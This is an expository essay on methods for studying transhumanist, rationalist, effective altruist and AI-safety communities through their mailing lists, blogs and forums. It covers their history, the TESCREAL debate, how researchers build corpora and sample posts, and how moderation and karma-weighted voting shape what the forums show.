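# Studying transhumanist, effective altruist and AI-risk communities through their blogs and forums

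## The communities, where they write, and what it means to study a discourse

Transhumanists, rationalists, effective altruists and people who work on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) form four overlapping communities that developed largely on the internet. Since the early 1990s, their members have argued on mailing lists, blogs and forums, often in public. Anthropologists, sociologists, journalists and some members read this writing to learn what these people believe, how they settle disagreements, and how their ideas reach AI companies and governments. To do this well, readers need to know something about who the members are and where they wrote, and to decide what kind of material they are reading.

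### The four groups

Transhumanists want to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits, especially ageing and death. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, and the movement to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The movement took shape in California, where the philosopher Max More and a collaborator, Tom Morrow, launched a journal and an institute under the name Extropy, chosen as the opposite of entropy. In 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Farman describes a mostly white and Anglo-American membership with a dominant libertarian streak, but also notes socially progressive, Mormon and Russian varieties. Bostrom (2005), writing as an insider, instead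 begins *A History of Transhumanist Thought* with a human desire for new capacities that he calls "as ancient as our species itself". This makes the movement easier to defend than a history that starts with Huxley would.

Rationalists try to reason with fewer biases. They gathered around the website LessWrong and its founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they rely heavily on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. They are hard to define by their beliefs. In a 2016 passage preserved on a LessWrong wiki page, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that transhumanism can't define them, because plenty of rationalists aren't transhumanists, and that Bayesian statistics can't either, because nearly everyone agrees that those are sometimes useful. He concluded that rationalists are a tribe, people who began with some differences from their neighbours,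 found something to rally around and then developed a culture. They befriend, employ and date one another. If he is right, a researcher who sorts people by a checklist of doctrines will misclassify many of them.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, named in 2011-12, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Some give to charities with strong evidence behind them, and others choose careers by the good they expect to do. Their causes range from global health to farmed animals to AI. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis 2022), a participant's account, describes at least four circles that converged between 2008 and 2012: Yudkowsky's institute and LessWrong; the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures; a utilitarian forum, Felicifia; and Oxford organisations around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby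 Ord. Many effective altruists came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

People who work on existential risk from AI want to prevent advanced systems from causing human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has existed since 2000. Most people in the field today would call their work "AI safety", a label whose scope is unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the obvious definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk.

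The groups share members partly because people moved from one to the next. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list before either had an institute. Later surveys give rough evidence that the overlap was large but far from total. Among effective altruists surveyed, the share who had first heard of EA through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8.2% in 2020, as EA grew. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents, about 22%, identified as effective altruists. There is still disagreement over whether to study the groups as a single movement.

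### The venues

The oldest of the main venues is the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post that introduces a searchable copy, lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange among its members. Messages were quick and covered many subjects. One folder of the archive, titled *Extropians*, holds 1,633 of them, with subject lines about cryonics, anti-ageing, a six-teraflop civilian computer and the 1999 Darwin Awards. Its dates run from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because somebody's computer clock was wrong, so sorting by date may misplace some messages. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, a writer who appears to be Max More says that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians. As a founder, More has reasons to think so, but the list's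 membership makes the claim plausible.

Yudkowsky then opened his own mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", on superintelligent AI and existential risk. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. What happened on the list explains why a website about cognitive bias later became a place to discuss worries about AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was exasperated by his correspondents' reasoning, tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem, and withdrew to do the AI research himself. When that went too slowly, he began teaching the rationality he thought such research required, hoping to train people to do it.

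Yudkowsky did this teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with him and Hanson as its main writers. The two men published essays there, often daily, that readers could follow in order and link to, rather than replies to a thread. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the starting material for LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The EA Forum's wiki entry *LessWrong* dates the founding to early March. Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, supplied much of the vocabulary that members still use. LessWrong added long comment threads and voting. Readers' votes give each post and user a score called karma, which affects what others see.

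At its peak LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013 many of its core writers stopped posting, and by 2016-17 activity had reached a low. The members' own history attributes the decline to the growth of the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, new organisations that took up people's time, and well-known writers wanting blogs where they needn't ask whether a topic was within bounds. Post counts alone might therefore mislead a researcher into thinking the movement was dying. In 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team under the programmer Oliver Habryka took over the site and rebuilt it.

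Felicifia dates from the same years but drew a different group. Seth Baum started it in 2006 as a personal blog and soon opened it to other writers. In 2008 Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper launched the version that most people remember, a conventional discussion board for utilitarians, who hold that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness. The EA Forum entry *Felicifia* lists earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), wild animal welfare and the timing of philanthropy among the ideas that contributors discussed there before they became central to EA. In a January 2010 thread, Anthis, then in high school, asked which careers a utilitarian should consider. Other users laid out three options: professional philanthropy, direct service and movement-building. Effective altruists still use this division, but they now call professional philanthropy "earning to give".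 Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were all active on the forum.

When LessWrong's writers scattered, many of their readers followed Scott Alexander to Slate Star Codex, the blog he had opened in 2013. According to the LessWrong wiki, it was the community's largest single point of engagement. It was one man's publication, with long essays and book reviews, but readers also held their own conversations in its open threads. Its successor, Astral Codex Ten, has followed the same pattern since January 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists open threads, some of them hidden from general readers, along with calls for meetup organisers, a book review, a photo-essay on a protest for pausing AI, and a post titled "Every Debate On Pausing AI".

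Effective altruists got their own forum in 2014. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*, its first content came from a group blog that early members had kept since 2012. Carey, who had helped to launch Felicifia, managed the forum for a time. In a comment on *Changes to the EA Forum*, he welcomed its transfer to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's umbrella organisation, because he had moved towards research and the Centre had grown. Volunteers had moderated the forum, but the Centre relaunched it with a dedicated team in 2018.

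The Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018, is the closest of these venues to a scientific journal. "Alignment" here means getting powerful AI systems to act according to human values. The forum replaced a smaller one that MIRI had run for two years, and Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* how it would serve both specialists and newcomers. Anything a member posts also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Members can also promote LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. Someone whose contributions they promote often becomes a candidate for membership.

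By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the AI Alignment Forum, but only 50 to 100 people could post there without review. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* tells professionals in the field that their job alone doesn't qualify them to do so. It expresses the hope that the site will become "the archive and library of the field", and gives three reasons for preferring a forum to journals: immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with peer review.

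That preference largely explains why so much of these communities' thinking is on record. In most sciences, researchers discuss early, uncertain ideas in corridors and at workshops, and the public sees only the paper. The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that people are welcome to post anything they would say to a colleague in the lab. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Those researchers needed somewhere to publish their work. The early members were also scattered, and many met through a search engine. Anthis, for example, found utilitarianism over a half-speed dial-up connection in rural Texas.

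Members have also cared about preserving the record from early on. In June 1999 another subscriber told Yudkowsky that the Extropians list had once been open only to paying members, that they were forbidden to copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early years. In his reply, *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria and said, in mock outrage, that he would now have to shoot the man. Later members have acted on this concern, including Louis Francini, who has kept an archive of Felicifia since 2020, two years after the forum became inaccessible.

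The record still has gaps, and it preserves finished arguments better than private persuasion. Yudkowsky estimated that five years of the Extropians list were lost. A commenter on the post about the list's searchable copy notes another gap of about a year and a half between the two surviving archives. Anthis writes that much of the email and social media discussion from the years when EA was forming is lost, and the Bay Area conversations that drew people away from LessWrong in 2013 left no public transcript.

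### One sentence, read in two ways

Someone who reads the sentence "AI could end humanity" will ordinarily ask whether it is true. To answer, the reader must first decide exactly what it means. "Could" covers a chance of one in a million and a chance of one in two. "AI" may mean the systems on sale now or something that nobody has built. "End" may mean that everyone dies, or that people survive with no say over their future. Once these meanings are fixed, the reader can weigh the evidence and arguments and judge the claim likely, unlikely, or too vague to assess.

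Someone who studies discourse asks what a writer is using a sentence to do, for whom, and in what vocabulary. The answers change with the setting, even when the claim stays much the same. The Alignment Forum's FAQ gives as the main reason for having a forum that misaligned AIs "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Few regular readers need persuading of this, but newcomers can learn from it which question the members treat as settled enough to work from. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, used the same idea to support an appeal for about $2 million. In September 2026 it served as an accusation. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported on an effort to cast Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as the face of AI "doomerism", a word that treats giving the warning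 as a personal defect.

Readers who check only the facts can still misunderstand these communities' vocabulary. Most people would take "existential risk" to mean extinction. Farman quotes a 2002 definition by Bostrom that also covers a future in which humans survive but humanity's potential "to develop into posthumanity" is permanently blocked. Farman finds this paradoxical and takes it as a sign that transhumanists value superior intelligence above the humans who exist. A more charitable reader might see only a fear of stagnation. Either way, two people can agree that existential risk from AI is serious while one is thinking of mass death and the other is also thinking of the loss of a posthuman future.

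Neither kind of reading can replace the other. A warning that brings in donations may still be correct. By showing that it brings them in, we learn something about the organisation but nothing about how likely the danger is. A member who is sure the warning is true can just as easily make the reverse mistake of thinking there is nothing left to explain about why it appears in a fundraiser or why it takes the form it does.

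### Discourse analysis, ethnography, epistemic culture

Discourse analysis is the study of how texts frame a subject, address an audience and serve social purposes, not whether their claims are true. It suits questions such as whether effective altruists describe their movement differently to outsiders than to one another. The analyst needs the texts and the context in which they were written, and can study them years afterwards.

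Ethnography is the anthropologist's method of spending a long time among people and recording what they do. Online ethnography, or netnography, applies it to the places where a group meets on the internet. It can answer questions about a group's habits, such as what happens when a newcomer posts a weak argument, who gets a second chance, and which rules are unwritten. Anthropologists have produced only a handful of sustained studies of transhumanists, by Farman's count, but those few have corrected the picture that American texts give. For instance, Anya Bernstein found that Russian transhumanists took a more collective approach, built around kin, than the rugged individualism a reader of Silicon Valley's writing would expect.

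An epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a group produces, checks and passes on what it counts as knowledge. The concept comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's 1999 work, and Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, discuss how academic and professional cultures exchange knowledge (their "alignment" has nothing to do with AI). Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, applied the idea to the communities described here, asking how people in AI safety develop and maintain their community through social, intellectual and organisational practices. They examined AI forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. They concluded that the overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. The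 practices are well chosen, because in each of them somebody decides what counts as good work. The claim that they add up to one coherent community is stronger, and it fits poorly with Alexander's remark about how many rationalists and transhumanists don't share each other's creed.

Members debate their own epistemic culture, though they seldom call it that. The Alignment Forum's founders treat votes and comments as a form of peer review. The EA Forum post *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* objects that many communities have tried to design institutions for seeking truth together, but peer review is the one that spread to every academic discipline and that governments rely on. The strength of this objection depends on whether wide adoption shows that peer review works best, or only that universities copy one another. Testing this would require following a sample of claims through both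 systems and comparing how many errors each caught.

An exchange on LessWrong shows how the approaches differ. Someone posted the abstract and introduction of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, and three comments followed. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't find the main takeaway, the poster apologised and explained that it was someone else's paper, and another comment proposed reformatting academic abstracts to make them easier to read on the site. A discourse analyst would see a conflict between two genres, the scholarly abstract and the forum post that opens with its point. An ethnographer would want months of similar threads before calling the reaction typical, since three comments are too few to establish that. A student of epistemic culture would notice that the first reader judged the paper by how much new information it offered for the effort of reading it.

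### Why outsiders want to know

Scholars were interested in these communities when they were obscure, and politics has since widened the audience. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name in September 2026. They accused the movement of promoting AI "doom". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) found critics who called the campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Two months later, Williams (2026) made nearly the opposite accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies and was too willing to hand the future to machines. Both accusations are about the beliefs of a large and divided group, so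 nobody can test them with a few chosen quotations.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's influence to its members' careers. A student joins a university club, reads the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading the forums in the evening. Such people, spread across industry, academia and policy organisations, keep the community's ideas in circulation wherever decisions about AI are made. Justin Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about the journal issue that published their study, introduces the issue with a blunter line from it: "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power".

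Lightcone Infrastructure makes the boldest claims. In its fundraising appeal, it says that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that almost twice as many people visited LessWrong in 2025 as in earlier years. It also says that the US vice president has read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress whose website Lightcone built. The traffic figure comes from ordinary web statistics. The other claims may be true, but Lightcone needs money and has a reason to want donors to believe them. As evidence of influence, it cites a remark that Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government research agency, made after a visit to China. He said the risks that people there wanted to discuss looked extremely similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He added that he didn't know enough of the history to say how much of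 the resemblance was causal.

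## Choosing whom to study and collecting the texts

Before collecting texts, a researcher has to decide whether transhumanists, rationalists, effective altruists and people worried about AI make up one movement or several. A researcher who assumes one movement can use a transhumanist's mailing-list message from 1996 to explain a grant an effective altruist made in 2020, but a researcher who assumes several must first show how the message and the grant are connected.

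### One bundle or several groups

The best-known argument that these communities form a single movement comes from the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They group seven sets of ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect technological change to exceed human understanding, perhaps because AI systems will improve themselves. Cosmists look forward to merging with technology and leaving biology behind. The acronym began as a convenience because writing about so many overlapping ideologies had become unmanageable, as Torres recalled in a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

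Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, but Torres had already set out the argument in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argues that the same individuals shaped several of the ideologies, that their communities have always overlapped, and that each new ideology grew out of earlier ones, which blurred the boundaries between them. Torres also argues that members of the bundle share a hope for a future in which technology lets people live indefinitely, settle space and number in the trillions. Because of this shared hope, Torres groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls it a moral obligation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who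 want faster AI development, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

The most serious charge comes from Torres and Gebru, who trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. As evidence, Torres notes that Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and that Bostrom lists among existential risks the chance that humans will evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. The Bostrom passage is the better evidence, because it shows a leading figure worrying about the same thing that eugenicists worried about. Huxley's presidency is relevant to the origins of transhumanism, but it is very weak evidence of what someone who donates to malaria charities believes today. Torres has inside knowledge from about a decade of taking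 part in these communities, but is now an opponent who regards them as dangerous.

Brennan replied at length in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, such as that AI will do much to determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem remarkably alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. But Brennan distinguishes the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it, and faults Torres for treating anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all, since an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

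Other members have made narrower objections. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist. The sociologist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism, complain that the label leaves out the progressive wing of each philosophy. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* objects to grouping niche ideas together just because the people involved overlap. Another member largely agreed with Torres, writing on the same forum that the overlap was obvious, except for cosmism, and that all the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

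Part of the trouble is Torres's definition of a TESCREAList as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". A researcher who selects people by that rule will always find that the ideologies share people, because the rule excludes anyone linked to only one. "Linked" is also vague. Torres's examples include both MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism, and Elon Musk, whose link to longtermism is mostly that he has praised it and said similar things.

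A fairer test would start from people chosen for some other reason. A researcher could draw 200 authors at random from each venue and count how many also write in the others. The 2016 LessWrong survey suggests the overlap would be partial. Effective altruists were far more common among respondents than in the general population, but they still made up only about a fifth of the sample, which is hard to reconcile with a single movement. The overlap is much greater among founders, so the bundle probably describes leaders better than ordinary members.

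Shared funders are easier to document but harder to interpret. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, so he connects an AI company to people who worry about such companies. That doesn't show that everyone he funds agrees with him. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive now as well as work on the far future. It would be stronger evidence of agreement if a funder dropped groups that rejected part of the bundle.

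A researcher using shared texts as evidence would check whether the groups cite the same works as authorities, and would separately count citations that attack a work. Whether groups share goals depends on how far ahead one looks. For example, Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite laws next year, though they may want much the same thing for the year 3000.

The "TESCREAL" bundle is a reasonable starting point for a history of ideas, but a bad one for a study of what members think or which policies they support. Researchers unsure which kind of study they are doing should label each text by group when they collect it, and allow more than one label. Groups are easy to merge later, but separating a corpus labelled only "TESCREAL" would require rereading everything.

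A researcher also cannot find the movement by searching for its supposed name, "TESCREAL". Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, but it is mainly critics who use the term, and they no longer all come from one political side. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in a Catholic magazine, uses it to describe a new religion that apes Catholicism. A search for the term would return a good corpus of hostile commentary but very little written by the people under discussion.

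### Gleiberman's corpus

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) asked whether the effective altruism movement presents itself differently to the public and to its committed members. As a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, she watched the movement's online spaces for four years and gathered over 12,000 items of text. She based the paper on 4,836 of them. Most date from 2006 to 2022, with a few from as early as 1996.

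| Where the items came from | Items | Share of all 4,836 | Share of forum items |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum | 849 | 17.6% | 70.9% |
| LessWrong | 242 | 5.0% | 20.2% |
| Felicifia | 106 | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Three forums together | 1,197 | 24.8% | 100% |
| Everything else | 3,639 | 75.2% | |

Three quarters of the items came from outside the three forums. Gleiberman drew on the websites, handbooks, tax forms, conference schedules and recordings of more than 233 organisations, and on the personal sites or blogs of about 90 leading figures. An item may be a short comment or a strategic plan, so the percentages, which count items, are little guide to the amount of text.

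The table also helps show where Gleiberman drew the boundary of effective altruism. She counts some rationalist and transhumanist organisations as affiliated with it, which puts her closer to Torres and Gebru than to Brennan. But only one item in twenty comes from LessWrong, which is enough to show that effective altruists discussed certain ideas there but far too little to describe LessWrong as a whole.

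Gleiberman found her sources by using a search engine to locate major references to effective altruism and following them to people, blogs and organisations. On the forums, she prioritised posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had marked as "front page" or "curated", debates about central ideas, and posts about outreach and how to talk about the movement. She read the most upvoted posts each week, looked at downvoted ones to see what the community disliked, and followed links inside posts to discussions she might have missed.

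These rules suit her question. Someone who wants to know how a movement plans its public image should read what its leaders write about public image, and a random sample would contain little of it. But the rules make the corpus useless for some other questions. If Gleiberman had reported that a third of her forum items concerned outreach, we could not have used that figure to estimate outreach's share of the whole forum, because it would have depended on how she selected the items. Her rules also give little weight to the movement's routine work, such as a deworming cost estimate that drew four comments, and to members who disagreed with the leaders but never became prominent.

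Showing that a view existed takes different evidence from showing how common it was. In 2007 Carl Shulman, later an influential figure in the movement, posted an agenda on Felicifia that Gleiberman calls virtually identical to today's longtermism. That post proves that someone in those circles held the view in 2007, however she found it. To learn how many Felicifia users agreed with him, she would need a sample chosen without regard to their views on the question.

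Gleiberman expects "grassroots effective altruists", her term for people who think the movement is about giving to the poor, to object that she has left them out. She replies that a small group founded the movement, runs its main organisations and influences its funding, so the leaders' version of effective altruism is a better guide to where the movement is going. That is a good reason to focus on leaders when studying the movement's strategy, but not when studying its members' beliefs. Gleiberman herself mentions committed effective altruists who know about the focus on AI and still prioritise people alive today.

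Researchers building a corpus of leaders' writing need to choose the leaders carefully, because job titles are a poor guide to influence. Gleiberman names Gwern on LessWrong and Utilitymonster on Felicifia as extremely influential people who wrote under pseudonyms. A list taken from organisations' staff pages would probably omit both.

### Ways of drawing a sample

Gleiberman mainly uses snowballing, which means starting from a few sources and following their links to others. It works well when nobody has a complete list of sources, as with a movement spread over hundreds of websites. But it favours sources that others link to and misses writers whom everyone ignored. This is a serious weakness for the TESCREAL dispute, because a snowball that starts with Bostrom will reach transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists within a few links and make them look like one network, whether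 or not most members of each group have heard of the others. Researchers would get better evidence by starting separately from several places, such as a cryonics newsletter, a malaria charity and a machine-learning blog, and recording how many links it takes for the trails to meet.

Researchers can use tags to collect texts on a subject. LessWrong has a page listing its topics, and the EA Forum groups posts in a similar way, including a tag for the strength of votes. Tags let researchers use the community's own categories and find posts that discuss a subject without using the obvious keyword. But people apply tags unevenly, so it's worth reading a hundred untagged posts from the same months to see how many belonged under the tag.

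Name changes cause similar trouble for keyword searches. William MacAskill published his early posts as Will Crouch. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was almost called High Impact Careers, and GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Searching only for the later names will make their activity appear to have begun later than it did.

The highest-voted posts are a fair guide to what the community rewards but a poor one to what members write, since most posts rank far lower. Many people begin with them because they are easy to find and readers evidently valued them.

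Random sampling is the best way to measure how common something is. A random sample of 400 posts lets a researcher estimate the share that discuss AI to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But it captures few examples of rare subjects. If one post in a hundred gives advice on talking to journalists, the sample will include only about four of them. A study like Gleiberman's could use a hand-picked set to examine how leaders discuss outreach and a random set to estimate how much of the forum discusses it.

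A random sample, though, requires a complete list to draw from. LessWrong and the EA Forum both have an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request posts and comments directly from their databases. Someone who downloads everything avoids most of the choices described so far, but ends up with more text than anyone can read closely.

A full download also includes many posts that members never read. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, an EA Forum user writes that the page listing every post might show 15 to 20 new ones in a day. Many of these are long, have a single upvote and come from brand-new users, and the user judged most of that group to be entirely AI-generated. A researcher who counted each such post as one effective altruist's opinion would badly misread the forum.

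Authors' own disclosures don't reliably identify posts written with AI. The EA Forum's moderators explained in July 2026 that when the forum asked authors to disclose their use of AI, some added needless disclosures, while others posted barely edited machine text and claimed to have revised it substantially. Under the policy in EA Forum (2026), the site is now trying automatic labels based on scores from the AI-text detector Pangram. The policy doesn't cover earlier posts, so it is the first explanation to rule out if the number of labelled posts jumps in July 2026.

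All these methods collect only what is online on the day of collection. For pages that have since changed or disappeared, researchers use web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies. Gleiberman used web archives to follow changes in organisations' mission statements and vocabulary, track staff moves between organisations, and recover deleted pages. The date on a copy shows when the archive saved the page, which may be long after somebody edited it. If a copy from March has the old mission statement and one from September has the new one, the organisation changed it between those dates. Researchers would need other evidence to claim that it did so in response to a scandal in June. A missing copy is even weaker evidence, because archives save some pages often and others never.

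### What the sites filter before anyone arrives

Even a complete download of a forum omits posts and comments that moderators rejected. The EA Forum holds each new user's first post or comment for a moderator to check, which it describes as a measure against spam. LessWrong's moderators also judge whether a first comment suits the site's "culture/values/goals". In the site's guide for new users, its lead moderator advises newcomers to show that they understand the basics of rationality and to answer arguments that others have already made there. He adds that standards are particularly high for newcomers who want to write about AI.

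Some of the agreement in style and vocabulary on LessWrong therefore comes from the selection of new members. The guide says newcomers may question common positions if they engage with the existing arguments. That will be hard for an outsider who thinks the whole framework is mistaken and hasn't read the hundreds of essays behind it.

Unlike most communities, LessWrong keeps its rejected posts public. The moderators explain in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that their judgement is fallible, that they often disagree with one another, and that they want outsiders to be able to catch their mistakes. LessWrong also publishes a log of deleted comments, restricted users and rejected posts, often with reasons. Researchers could take 200 accepted and 200 rejected first posts about AI, remove the names and verdicts, and ask readers from outside the community to rate the quality of the arguments.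 If critical posts were rejected more often than friendly ones of equal quality, that would be evidence of bias. If they weren't, the moderators could fairly say that they filter for quality.

Votes affect how many people see a post. On the EA Forum, new posts and posts with more karma appear higher on the front page. A few early votes can bring a post more readers and then more votes, so karma partly depends on who was online in the first hours. The standard advice on LessWrong is to upvote whatever one wants to see more of. Users of both sites can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and on the EA Forum only the vote of appreciation counts towards karma. A comment's high karma is therefore not proof that the community agrees with it.

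Some subjects attract more votes regardless of a post's quality. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* explains that karma measures appeal to the whole audience, so a post that only a fraction of readers can follow will score lower. Nearly everyone on the EA Forum has an opinion about effective altruism, but few can assess a paper on shrimp welfare. Anyone who reads the top posts will therefore overestimate how much effective altruists write about their own movement. The EA Forum post *Revisiting the karma system* also reports substantial karma inflation, which favours recent posts. An all-time list will underrepresent the early years as a result, but a researcher can correct for this by taking the top posts of each year.

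### Weighted votes and the "top posts"

Votes also differ in strength. According to a wiki page by the LessWrong user jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding down the button, is worth one point from a newcomer, six at 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and sixteen at 500,000. EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same scale.

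Suppose a researcher wants the top two of four posts. In this invented example, new users have no karma and veterans have 10,000.

| Post | Votes | Score if every vote counted once | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Beginner's guide to malaria charities | 30 upvotes from new users | 30 | 30 |
| B. Dispute over the movement's leadership | 4 strong upvotes from veterans | 4 | 36 |
| C. Report on farmed fish | 10 ordinary upvotes from users with 1,000 karma | 10 | 20 |
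| D. Outsider's criticism of AI forecasts | 20 upvotes from new users, 2 strong downvotes from veterans | 18 | 2 |

Posts B and A rank first and second by karma, but A and D would if every vote counted equally. The votes of four people move B from last place to first, and the votes of two people move D from second place to last. A researcher who relied on the karma ranking would report that the community cares about its leadership and has no interest in criticism of AI forecasts, although 20 of the 22 people who voted on that criticism wanted to see more of it.

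Real cases will usually be less extreme. One commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was alarmed that insiders could have sixteen times an outsider's voting power, but another had just pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma. Below that level, a strong vote is worth at most nine points. Most voters cast ordinary votes most of the time, which differ in weight by at most one point.

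Members disagree about whether weighting votes by karma does harm. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, argued that it encourages groupthink because people who hold the dominant views gain karma from one another, and with it more power to reward those views. In the replies, which appear under *Vote power should scale with karma*, a defender said that weighted votes help make moderation sustainable and that people with high karma tend to judge content well. The defender had rarely seen strong downvotes used to bury good posts. Another member worried that a minority casting strong votes could hide a comment that most voters liked, and asked whether heavy weighting gave better results than light weighting. Nobody in the exchange produced data. Someone with access to the individual votes could measure the weighting's effect on rankings by recalculating a year's rankings with equal votes and counting how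 many posts changed places.

Outside researchers can't see who cast which vote, but they can record the number of votes along with the score. A post with 36 points from 30 votes has wider support than one with 36 points from four votes, which ranks as high only because of a few veterans. Anyone using a list of top posts could rank posts once by score and once by number of votes, then report which appear on only one list.

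### What a study has to report

A study should report enough for another researcher to rebuild the corpus, or at least see where a rebuilt one would differ. It should state the rule for who belongs to the movement and show how the rule applies to a few hard cases, such as a machine-learning researcher who attended one effective altruist conference or a critic with 3,000 karma. For snowballing, the study should give the starting pages, the exact search terms and dates, and the point at which the researcher stopped following links. For top posts, it should give the date of collection and the ranking used, because karma keeps changing, and for a random draw, the full list and the method of drawing from it.

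The study should also say what counts as one item, how many items the researcher set aside, and why. More than 7,000 of the items Gleiberman collected are not among the 4,836. She links to the sources she quotes, so readers can check her quotations in context, and she lists her selection rules more openly than many qualitative researchers do. But her appendix gives only a representative list of forums and blogs, and a rule such as "core movement members" leaves much to her judgement. Two people who followed her description would probably collect different sets of posts. She could measure the difference by asking a colleague to apply the rules to 100 candidate posts and counting how often the colleague's choices matched her own.

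Researchers using material from online forums should record each post's permanent address, the time of download and any archived copy used, along with the forum's rules on moderation, voting and AI-written text at the time. If they publish addresses instead of full texts, some posts will have vanished by the time anyone checks, but the published dataset won't preserve posts that people later delete, such as those they wrote as teenagers.

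## Observing silently, taking part or interviewing

Researchers have studied these communities by reading forum posts without contacting the people who wrote them, by attending meetings, and by interviewing members. The choice of method affected whom they could reach, how openly people spoke, and how much others can check.

### Watching without taking part

Gleiberman watched effective altruists online for four years without opening accounts on the forums she read or trying to enter private Slack or Discord channels. She also sought no interviews. She expected members to be less candid with her than they were with one another in public, because the Centre for Effective Altruism and other leading organisations control much of how outsiders see the movement.

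Members could not tailor their posts to a researcher they didn't know about, and no organisation could shut her out by refusing permission. She followed the EA Forum week by week, so she could also see what members were arguing about and voting down, which is hard to reconstruct from a download made years later.

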